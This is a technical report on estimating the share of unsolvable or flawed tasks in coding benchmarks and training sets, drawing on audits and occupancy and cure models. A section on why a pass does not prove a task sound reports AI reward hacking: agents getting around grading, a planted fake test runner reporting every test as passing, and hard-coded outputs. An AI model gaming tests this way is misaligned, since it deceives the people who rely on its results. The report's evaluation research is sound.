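People who checked 150 tasks from the fine-tuning data found that 12.7% had wrong expected outputs and 10% were not well defined. Nearly all of the wrong outputs were in tasks that asked for a function without specifying how to read input and print results, and whose tests expected empty output. A correct program would fail every such test, so this fault could account for part of the 36.9%. It is easy to repair, and Wu and colleagues later added a rule to catch it.

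### Nineteen agents on SWE-bench Verified

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent was a language model combined with a framework, the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. The study covered 14 models and eight frameworks, and each agent attempted each task once, apart from a few missing runs. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent and 55 (11%) were solved by none.

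The 19 agents' solve rates ranged from 15% to 79%. If all tasks were equally hard and the agents failed independently, all 19 would fail on about one task in 50 million. The failures are concentrated on particular tasks, but they would be whether those tasks were unsolvable, very hard, or of a kind that all the agents handle badly.

The panel also gives fewer independent results than it has agents, because agents that use the same strong model in different frameworks have the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção note that another set of agents might change which tasks count as never solved.

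Twelve of the 55 tasks have reference patches that change at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of them would take under 15 minutes and the other eight up to an hour. In all 12, the best agent found the file that the reference patch changes, and in ten it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the agents lack "architectural reasoning". They argue that in ten of the tasks the agent repaired the symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

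Their main example is a bug in the plotting library matplotlib. On some screens the library doubles a figure's resolution internally, and saving the figure stores the doubled value, so each save and reload doubles it again. The reference patch changes three lines so that the library saves the original value. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it in four files that deal with display.

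Bad engineering may well explain these failures, but over-strict tests would produce much the same pattern, in which agents find the right file, write a plausible patch and fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção diagnosed the failures by comparing the agents' patches with the reference, but a correct patch can differ from the reference.

They label one Django task "Issue's fix → Redesign", which suggests that the agent failed after following a fix proposed in the issue, while the project chose a different one. The 12 tasks also have an average of 2.42 tests that the patch must turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.24 for similar tasks that every agent solves, so there are more tests that could require something the task statement doesn't mention.

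Human annotators had already screened the benchmark for clear statements and fair tests, which counts in the tasks' favour. But OpenAI's 2026 audit found flawed tests in many of the benchmark's tasks that models often fail, so the screening isn't conclusive. For the matplotlib task, one could apply the agent's patch and repeat the steps in the bug report. If the resolution still doubles, the agent failed; otherwise, the tests may have rejected a working fix.

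### Long tasks that no model completes

The share of never-solved tasks is much higher in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026). Nine models attempted each of 69 long tasks four times, and 38 tasks (55%) remained unsolved after all 36 attempts. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of a programming language to the next. The model builds on its own earlier code and must pass every step.

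Most of the failures here probably reflect difficulty, because long chains are hard to complete even when each step is manageable. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each of eight steps completes the whole chain only 17% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 56.8% of the individual steps but succeeds in only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks.

Zeng and colleagues also took more care than most to keep the tests fair. Every step has a reference solution and went through two rounds of review by experienced engineers, who compared the instructions with the tests. Where possible, the tests come from official test suites or published specifications, which the model either has access to or is given a reference to.

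Time limits explain few of the failures, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of their time budget. Some failures were real mistakes. In one task, a model's page-layout program passed all the public tests but sized certain elements incorrectly. In another, a model reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written itself, which contradicted the specification in its workspace.

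However, long chains also magnify flaws, because one over-strict test in one step is enough to make a whole task unsolvable. The benchmark has 574 steps, so 38 bad ones, or 6.6%, could account for all 38 unsolved tasks if each fell in a different task. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may still reject correct behaviour. The first steps to check would be those that no attempt ever passed. If models pass every step of a task at some point but never all in one attempt, difficulty is the better explanation.

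### Why a pass does not prove a task sound

A model can pass some unsolvable tasks with a lucky guess, although the calculations so far have treated them as never passing. Suppose a test requires an arbitrary choice that a model happens to make 5% of the time. The model then has a 34% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts, and a 96% chance in 64. Extra attempts therefore remove some unsolvable tasks from the never-solved group, along with tasks that are hard but solvable.

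A model may also remember the original fix. In one group of training attempts that Zhang and colleagues examined, the two successful attempts reproduced a sentence from the project's own fix. Four others failed only the test that checked for that sentence. Whether the model remembered the sentence or guessed it, the task has a nonzero solve rate, so a solve-rate filter would keep it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' training sets, flawed tasks that survive the filter make up 16.6% of all tasks.

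A third possibility is that the model exploits the tests. *ImpossibleBench* showed that models sometimes pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found four tasks that no ordinary attempt solved but that agents could pass by getting around the grading. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own tests and passed one step by planting a fake test runner that reported every test as passing.

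Cheating often fails when the tests are hidden, though. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 answers from a trained model and found 60 with hard-coded sample outputs or constant guesses. Of these, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other also contained a correct general solution.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that at least one frontier model solved each of its 642 tasks, and treats this as independent confirmation that all of them are solvable. This seems fair for most of the tasks, because the frontier models each solve about 99% of the full set and several systems are unlikely to make the same lucky guess. However, they could all have memorized the same public fix. If only one system passes a task, that is much weaker evidence, and someone should read the patch before counting the task as solvable.

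## Estimating the share from the spread of solve counts

Solve counts across the whole dataset give some indication of how hard its tasks are, which attempts at a single task can't do. If many tasks are solved only once or twice in eight attempts, others of similar difficulty probably went unsolved by chance. If hardly any are, the never-solved tasks look more like a separate group.

### A model with two groups

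Suppose that a share π of the tasks has a solve rate of exactly zero for some solver, and that the solve rates of the other tasks follow some distribution between 0 and 1. (π is just a label here, not 3.14.) With *n* independent attempts at each task,

P(no pass in n) = π + (1 − π) × E[(1 − p)ⁿ]

The last term is the chance that a task with solve rate *p* fails every attempt, averaged over the tasks in the second group. If we call this average *M* and the never-solved share *N*, then

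π = (N − M) / (1 − M)

*M* can't be negative, so π can't be larger than *N*, and the never-solved share is an upper bound on the share of tasks that the solver cannot pass at all. It isn't an upper bound on the share of tasks with other kinds of flaws. For example, half of a dataset could have over-strict tests while only 5% of its tasks are never solved, if solvers usually happen to make the choices that the tests require.

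The bound can also be very loose, because π includes sound tasks that the solver can't solve. For example, Nguyen's small model never solved 83 of 128 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 65%.

Ecologists use the same model to estimate how many places a species lives in. A volunteer who visits a pond several times and hears no toads can't tell whether the pond has none or they were quiet each time. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) analysed visits to 29 wetland sites in Maryland. Volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that toads lived at 49%. A pond without toads corresponds to an unsolvable task, so in this report's terms the never-solved share was 66% and π was estimated at 51%.

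That analysis didn't allow for unexplained differences in how easy the toads were to detect at different sites. Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, added these differences to the model, which gives the formula above. Statisticians call it a zero-inflated binomial mixture because it gives more zeros than the second group alone would produce.

### An example with 1,000 tasks

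Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and never solves 300 of them. To estimate π, we need a distribution for the solve rates of the solvable tasks. A common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives

M = b/(a+b) × (b+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (b+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

With *a* = *b* = 1, all solve rates are equally likely, so *M* is 1/9, or 11.1%, and π is about 21%. With *a* = *b* = ½, the distribution is U-shaped, with many tasks that the model almost always solves and many that it almost never solves. *M* is then 19.6%, and π is about 13%. The estimated number of unsolvable tasks among the same 300 is 213 in the first case and 129 in the second.

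The other 700 tasks can help us choose between the two. These are the counts that each version predicts:

| Passes in eight attempts | Uniform solve rates | Beta(½, ½) solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, unsolvable | 212.5 | 128.9 |
| 0, solvable | 87.5 | 171.1 |
| 1 | 87.5 | 91.2 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 65.1 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 67.0 |
| 6 | 87.5 | 73.7 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 91.2 |
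| 8 | 87.5 | 171.1 |

The uniform version predicts that 87.5 tasks will pass all eight times, and chance would rarely move the actual count more than about 20 from that. A count of about 170 would clearly show that the uniform version is wrong, so the data can easily distinguish these two distributions.

Most of the evidence comes from the easy tasks, although the tasks solved exactly once are the most like the ones that were missed. The number solved exactly once is nearly the same in both versions (87.5 and 91.2). The easy tasks affect the estimate only because a single formula describes both ends of the distribution, and real tasks needn't follow it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* about predicting success over many attempts, where distinguishing a solve rate of 25% from one of 75% provides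 little or no information.

The 300 never-solved tasks don't help choose the distribution either, because π can take whatever value is needed to match their number. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (Hwang, Stoklosa and Chen, 2022) shows, for a closely related model, that fitting the distribution to the nonzero counts and then estimating the share of empty sites gives the same answer as fitting both together.

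The worst option is to assume that all solvable tasks are equally hard. If the counts look like the uniform column, the best single solve rate is about 56%. A task with that solve rate almost never fails eight times in a row, so nearly every never-solved task counts as unsolvable, and the estimate of π is 29.9%. Hwang and colleagues prove that ignoring this kind of variation leads to underestimating how many sites a species occupies, which for coding tasks corresponds to overestimating π.

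### How much more attempts help

With 80 attempts per task instead of eight, *M* falls to 1.2% for uniform solve rates and 6.3% for Beta(½, ½). The two versions now predict different never-solved counts, 222 and 184. If the actual count is 200, the estimates of π are 19.0% and 14.6%, a gap of 4.4 percentage points instead of 8.4. Adding more tasks with eight attempts each would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't bring the two estimates closer.

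How quickly *M* falls depends on how many solvable tasks have solve rates close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that if the density of solve rates near zero is proportional to p^(c−1), *M* eventually falls in proportion to 1/n^c. For the uniform distribution, *c* is 1, so ten times as many attempts cut *M* to a tenth. For Beta(½, ½), *c* is ½, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts.

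*M* may fall even more slowly in real data than in either of these cases. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fitted a beta distribution to published results for several models on coding and mathematics problems, and the value corresponding to *c* was typically around 0.35. With that value, cutting *M* to a tenth would take about 720 times as many attempts.

Levi's formula also includes a ceiling on the share of problems that a model solves with unlimited attempts. This ceiling is mathematically equal to 1 − π, but Levi attributes it to the models' imperfections and doesn't consider broken tests. Levi's analysis is the closest published one to the analysis described here. No one appears to have fitted the two-group model to the solve counts of a code training set to estimate how many of its tasks are unsolvable.

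Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution directly to solve counts, including counts for CodeContests problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. However, they assume that every solve rate is above zero, so their model fixes π at zero instead of estimating it.

Their sampling method could still be useful for finding the last solvable tasks. It always chooses a task with the fewest passes so far and, among those, one with the fewest attempts. If the set contains unsolvable tasks, the method would stop attempting each solvable task after its first pass and eventually attempt only the tasks that have never been solved. However, their proof that the estimates converge would no longer apply, because it requires every task to keep getting passes.

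### The hardest solvable tasks

Some solvable tasks could be so hard that we can't distinguish them from unsolvable ones, however many attempts we make. A task with a solve rate of one in 100,000 has a 99.9% chance of going unsolved in 80 attempts. We would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once.

The next table shows three datasets of 1,000 tasks as the number of attempts grows. The first two are the versions from the example. The third replaces the 212.5 unsolvable tasks in the uniform version with tasks that pass once in 100,000 attempts, so all its tasks are solvable.

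| Attempts per task | Uniform, π = 21% | Beta(½, ½), π = 13% | Uniform plus extremely hard tasks, π = 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 80 | 222 | 184 | 222 |
| 800 | 213 | 146 | 212 |
| 8,000 | 213 | 134 | 196 |
| 100,000 | 213 | 130 | 78 |

Nobody could distinguish the first dataset from the third with 800 attempts per task. An estimate of π from solve counts therefore always depends on an assumption about the hardest solvable tasks. In practice, we assume that few solvable tasks are thousands of times harder than the ones we see pass.

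The problem arises with ordinary solve rates as well as in such extreme cases. Ecologists know this from capture–recapture studies, which estimate the size of an animal population from how often each animal gets caught. The animals that nobody catches correspond to solvable tasks with no passes. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same captures for populations of very different sizes. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) added that this remains true even if every animal has some minimum chance of getting caught.

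One of Link's examples translates easily to coding tasks. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of 1,280 tasks, with these results:

| Passes in four attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 630 | 280 | 180 | 120 | 70 |

One explanation is that every task is solvable and the solve rates follow a beta distribution with *a* = ½ and *b* = 1½. Another is that 427 tasks are unsolvable, 640 have a solve rate of 25% and 213 have a solve rate of 75%. Both explanations predict exactly the same five numbers, so π could be 0% or 33%, and repeating the experiment on a million tasks wouldn't show which. A fifth attempt at each task would distinguish these two explanations, but other pairs would still make identical predictions.

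The example comes from Link's reply to Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, who defend models of this kind in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006). They prove that the answer is unique if we know which family the distribution belongs to. For beta distributions, three rounds of captures are enough. Link accepts the proof but finds it "not very reassuring", since people usually choose a family for convenience and can't tell from the data whether it was the right one.

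Farcomeni and Tardella (2009) also disagree with Link, arguing that using the capture data more fully does identify the population size. That doesn't help with the 1,280 tasks, because each possible count, including zero, is as likely under one explanation as under the other. No statistical method can choose between them without further information.

The same thing happens with real surveys. Royle analysed records from 50 roadside stops, each visited 11 times. Observers saw no tree swallows at 21 of the stops (42%). Three different distributions for the detection rate fitted the data about equally well, but the resulting estimates of the share of stops without tree swallows, which corresponds to π, were 8%, 22% and about a third.

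Dorazio and Royle (2003), in *Mixture models for estimating the size of a closed population*, found in simulations that the usual measures of fit don't reliably identify the right distribution. They recommend using prior knowledge about why detection rates vary. For coding tasks, that knowledge might include the same model's success rate on similar tasks with carefully checked tests.

A stronger solver should help too. In Royle's simulations, the competing distributions gave much more similar estimates when detection rates were further from zero, so choosing the wrong one mattered less. Making 10 or 20 visits instead of five made it only slightly easier to tell the distributions apart.

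The counts do provide one small piece of information without any assumption about the family. If *f₁* tasks pass once and *f₂* pass twice, then, apart from chance variation, the number of solvable tasks with no passes is at least

(n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With the uniform counts in the 1,000-task example, the minimum is about 38, so at most about 262 of the 300 never-solved tasks can have a solve rate of zero, and the upper bound on π falls from 30% to about 26%. No similar argument raises the lower bound, which stays at zero.

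### What a plateau shows

If the never-solved share stops falling as attempts increase, the remaining tasks may be unsolvable, but the plateau does not prove it. Medical statisticians face the same problem with cure models, which they use when some patients will never relapse. The share of patients without a relapse falls at first and then may level off, and the height of the plateau is an estimate of the share who are cured. For coding tasks, attempts correspond to time, the first pass to the relapse, and unsolvable tasks to cured patients.

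Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that the estimate requires "sufficient follow-up". The study must last long enough for every uncured patient to relapse. Otherwise, cured patients look the same as patients who will relapse later.

Coding tasks can never fully meet this condition, because a task with a tiny solve rate can remain unsolved after any number of attempts. But we can hope that few solvable tasks remain unsolved. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) states a similar medical requirement, that the share of susceptible patients without a relapse be close to zero.

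Looking at the graph isn't enough to establish this. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a plateau by eye can lead people to overestimate the cured share. In the table above, the third dataset has a convincing plateau between 80 and 800 attempts even though none of its tasks are unsolvable.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a more formal check called RECeUS. The first step is to test whether a cure model fits better than an ordinary one and whether the estimated cured share is above 2.5%. The second is to divide the estimated share of uncured patients without a relapse by the share of all patients without one. This ratio must be below 0.05. For coding tasks, it is *M*/*N*.

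In the 1,000-task example with eight attempts, the ratio is 0.37 for uniform solve rates and 0.65 for Beta(½, ½), so both fail badly. Passing would take about 90 attempts per task with uniform solve rates and about 7,000 with Beta(½, ½). The check is useful as a warning against stopping too early, but it uses the fitted distribution, so it wouldn't detect the extremely hard tasks in the third dataset.

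Other methods try to correct for follow-up that is too short. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of rare large or small values, to extrapolate the end of the curve. This doesn't require choosing a particular distribution, but it still assumes the curve continues in a regular way beyond the data.

A plateau across increasingly strong models is even harder to interpret, because the formula for how the never-solved share should fall with more attempts doesn't cover how it should fall as models improve. The share may level off because the remaining tasks are unsolvable, or because all the models have some limitation in common. In the X-Coder comparison, the share of tasks on which a model passed very few tests fell slowly across the first three models, then dropped by about two-thirds with GPT-5-High.

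A drop is more informative than a plateau because it shows that some of the remaining tasks were solvable, provided that the new passes don't come from lucky guesses or memorized fixes.

### Over-strict tests that luck can pass

The two-group model treats any task with a nonzero solve rate as solvable, so it misclassifies unsolvable tasks that can pass by luck. Suppose there are 100 of these, each with a 10% solve rate. After eight attempts, about 43 of them have no passes, 38 have one, 15 have two and the rest have more. Since all 100 have nonzero solve rates, even a perfect fit would leave them out of π.

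They also distort the rest of the estimate. Their one or two passes make it look as if the dataset contains many hard but solvable tasks. The fitted distribution then has more tasks near zero, *M* goes up, and the estimate counts some tasks that can't pass as solvable tasks that failed by chance.

Lucky passes also mean that the share of tasks never solved is no longer an upper bound on the share that are unsolvable. It is still an upper bound on the share with a solve rate of zero.

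Ecologists have the same difficulty when an observer records a species at a site where it doesn't live, having mistaken another species for it. MacKenzie and colleagues assume this never happens. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, warn that even a low rate of false detections can cause extreme bias in the estimated share of occupied sites. They give unoccupied sites their own detection rate instead of fixing it at zero.

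Applying Royle and Link's model to coding tasks would mean fitting one group of tasks that pass only by luck and another that pass on merit. However, *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) points out that the model can't distinguish false detections from real differences in how easy the species is to detect. Similarly, a task with one pass in eight attempts may be hard, or it may require a lucky guess. The count is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the patch that passed.

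A model of this type also needs a fair number of attempts per task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated yes-or-no judgments by language models using two groups with beta-distributed rates, neither fixed at zero. In simulations with three judgments per item, about half of the fits gave no usable margin of error, compared with at most 15% when there were more judgments.

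## What audits of samples find, and how to turn them into a share

Solve counts show that models fail a task but not why. In an audit, people or models read the task statement and the tests and judge whether a correct solution would pass. The best-documented audits cover evaluation benchmarks, though Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set. They note that human screening has focused on evaluation sets while training data gets coarser checks. The percentages from benchmark audits are therefore only indirect evidence about training sets, but the same methods work for both.

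### Choices that shape an audit

Auditors first choose which tasks to inspect. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a screening of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original SWE-bench, so its percentages are estimates for all of SWE-bench. Most later audits were limited to tasks that models fail or that an automated filter had flagged, so their percentages apply only to those tasks.

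Auditors also need a rule for combining verdicts. In the 2024 screening, three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the statement was too vague and on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. The highest of the three ratings counted for each question, and a 2 or 3 was considered severe. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests and 38.3% had vague statements. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, and concedes that this was probably overzealous.

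If each of the three developers wrongly objects to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, at least one will object to 27% of sound tasks, but two or more will object to only 2.8%.

Aggarwal and Hu used the same ratings but counted only tasks where all three developers objected to the tests, the issue was clear and there was no other major problem. These conditions held for 112 of the 1,699 tasks, or 6.6%. This underestimates the share of tasks with unfair tests because it leaves out tasks with several problems, but the gap between 6.6% and 61.1% shows how much the estimate depends on the rule for counting tasks.

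What the judge sees also affects the verdict. A judge may take the reference patch for the only reasonable fix if it is shown, or call a detail arbitrary if the surrounding code that makes it obvious is hidden. Aggarwal and Hu's two language-model judges saw only the statement and the tests. Adding the reference patch changed 5 of 138 verdicts, no more than the 6 that changed when the same prompt was run twice. Solve rates can also influence a judge, who may blame the tests when every model fails. Zhang and colleagues did not show their judges the solve rates.

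Auditors can disagree about what counts as a flaw even when they agree on the facts. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, the issue reports a bug with negative hours, and the tests also check negative minutes. Brand and Denain, who audited part of the benchmark in 2025, counted this task as invalid. On Aggarwal and Hu's scale, tests that try the same function on related inputs are fair, so the task would probably count as valid.

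Finally, auditors can rely on reading or require evidence from running code, such as a reasonable fix that the tests reject. Aggarwal and Hu did something close to this after their judges had finished. They had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets some wrong patches through. When the model was made to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that the flags mostly identify real problems.

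### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that survived the 2024 screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second, closer audit of the 138 of these that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

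At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of them, the tests enforce details of one particular implementation. For example, one task from the code checker pylint is to show type hints in diagrams, but the tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A solution that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests check anything. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover behaviour that the task statement leaves out. One of these comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the statement describes only one. The remaining seven flawed tasks have other problems.

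If the engineers were right, these 82 tasks mean that at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. The audit's 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks it covered, which were chosen because o3 had trouble with them. Unfair tests are one reason a model has trouble, so the rate should be far lower among the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. Applying 59.4% to all 500 tasks, which would give 297 flawed tasks, would therefore be a mistake.

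The 16% is a minimum for the share of tasks that are flawed, not the share that are unsolvable. The audit could include a task that o3 solved in, say, 40 of 64 runs, so some of the 82 flawed tasks may have over-strict tests but still be solved often. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" even for the most capable model or human, which doesn't separate the difficult tasks from the impossible ones.

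A later solve doesn't settle whether a task is solvable, because the model may have passed from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a parameter named edit_only that the statement doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. But OpenAI gives evidence of memory for only this one of the 31, and some of the others may have been easier than OpenAI judged.

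### Estimating the share for the whole set

To estimate the flawed share of the whole benchmark, someone would also have to audit a random sample of the 362 easier tasks, say 60 of them. If none of the 60 were flawed, the formula used earlier for runs of failures would put the flawed share of the easier tasks below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This would add at most 18 flawed tasks, so the flawed share of the whole benchmark would be between 16% and 20%.

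This is a simple case of stratified sampling. The auditors divide the dataset into groups (strata), for example by solve rate, inspect a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the groups:

flawed share of the dataset = sum over groups of (group's share of the dataset × flawed share in the group's sample)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tasks and the auditors inspect 50 from each of three groups.

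| Group | Tasks | Flawed in a sample of 50 | Estimated flawed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 100 | 30 (60%) | 60 |
| Sometimes solved | 300 | 10 (20%) | 60 |
| Almost always solved | 600 | 1 (2%) | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 41 of 150 (27%) | 132 (13.2%) |

The correct estimate is 13.2%. The raw 27% is about twice as high because never-solved tasks make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the dataset. The correct estimate has a sampling error of roughly 4 percentage points either way, compared with 5 points for 150 tasks drawn from the whole dataset without grouping. More than half of the uncertainty in the 13.2% estimate comes from the sometimes-solved group, so extra reviews would help most there.

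In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) made a rougher estimate of this kind before OpenAI's second audit. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying the 35% to all 85 gives about 30 tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five systems solved gives 10%. They concluded that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid, which is lower than OpenAI's later minimum of 16%.

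The gap comes mainly from the rate of flaws, 35% against OpenAI's 59%, and the choice of tasks explains little of it. If 10% of the 500 tasks are invalid, that is 50 tasks. At a rate of 35%, they would come from about 143 hard tasks, close to OpenAI's 138.

Part of that could be sampling error, the luck of which tasks were in the sample. Brand and Denain don't say whether they drew their 40 tasks at random, but even if they did, the 95% interval around 35% runs only from about 22% to 50%. Most of the rest is probably judgment error, meaning wrong or inconsistent verdicts on the tasks people inspected. Brand and Denain weren't lenient with the tests, as the negative-minutes task shows, and they describe their standard as deliberately strict. Having six or more engineers read each task may have turned up more problems. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for flaws that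 auditors tend to overlook.

### Why the figures for SWE-Bench Pro differ

The 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro have had several audits, with results from 12% to 66%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task with access to its repository and could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions from the statement, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts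 exclude any broken tasks among them.

OpenAI's four main categories of problem are tests that are too strict, statements that omit something the tests require, statements that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that cover too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the statement specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so any solution that follows the statement fails.

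Tests that cover too little don't make a task unsolvable. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. Without these tasks, the engineers' figure falls from 34.1% to about 25% and the agents' from 27.4% to about 23%. The two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks reject correct solutions, and differ mainly over weak tests. (The subtraction is approximate, since a task can have more than one problem.)

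An independent auditor who reviewed the whole public set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because of ambiguous statements or tests that require details such as an exact class name. This is one person's count, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's, but it covers roughly the same defects as the 23–25% figure and gives a similar result.

The team behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* went further and tried to repair the tasks. Its figures come from different stages of that work.

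| Count | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the last two automated audits | 200 | 27% |
| Discarded | 89 | 12% |
| Repaired or discarded | 480 | 66% |

The flags on the 200 tasks were unconfirmed and covered every kind of defect, including statements that give away the solution. (OpenAI's agents also arrived at 200 tasks, but in a separate review, so these may not be the same ones.) Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags and rejected those on 45 tasks.

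The 12% reflects the engineers' rules for repairs. They would add a missing requirement to a statement, but they wouldn't write new tests or change a statement to agree with a wrong test. A task whose remedy lay in its tests therefore had to go, even if it was perfectly solvable. The 66% includes every task with at least one change to its own files. The breakdown by defect shows what these totals contain:

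| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Can a correct solution fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Yes |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Yes |
| Statement gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | No |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 | Usually not |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Mostly no |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

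More than half of the 480 tasks are in the row for grading and environment. For 223 of these, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as running one package's tests instead of the whole repository's. Some of the old settings caused crashes and timeouts, but an edited file doesn't prove that correct solutions to that task had been failing. Such faults can also be fixed without changing the task itself.

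The first two rows most closely match the problems that make a task unsolvable. They add up to 156 tasks, or 21% of the original 731, which is within the independent auditor's range and slightly below OpenAI's adjusted figures. Only 27 of the 89 discarded tasks come from these rows.

Even the 21% depends on a strict criterion. The engineers required the statement to mention any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks. In a final review of the whole set, they added 94 of the 119 missing requirements and corrected two contradictions, all in tasks that the last two audits hadn't flagged. If we count only the defects that an audit had flagged, the count falls from 156 tasks to 60, or 8%. A programmer who made the natural choice could presumably have solved some of the other 96 without the corrections.

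The paper gives one direct measure of how much the missing text mattered. Of 27 repaired statements, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier combination of model and agent software had failed. For each of the other nine, at least one combination had succeeded despite the missing text.

To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the edited statement. The edit went into the new version only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Such a pass, like a pass by a model, is stronger evidence that a task is solvable than a pass by the reference patch, but it doesn't prove that the tests accept every correct solution. After the repairs, each of the 642 remaining tasks has been solved by at least one AI system, though luck or memorized solutions could explain some of those passes.

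Two other figures for SWE-Bench Pro are easy to confuse with these. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of the public tasks (35%), but they scored 143 of them as only mildly over-strict, meaning that the tests accept only one of several valid choices. The paper *DeepSWE* found that the hidden tests had rejected reasonable solutions in 24% of 789 attempts. The share of tasks affected may differ, because a few bad tasks with many attempts each could account for much of that 24%.

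### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a judge's error rates are known, we can correct the share of tasks it flags. Its *sensitivity* is the share of flawed tasks that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound tasks that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged tasks consist of the flawed ones it catches and the sound ones it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

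*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 27% of a dataset. (These error rates are invented, so the result isn't an estimate for SWE-Bench Pro.) The true share of flawed tasks is (0.27 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.75, or 16%. In a set of 1,000 tasks, the judge would flag 144 of the 160 flawed tasks and 126 of the 840 sound ones, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

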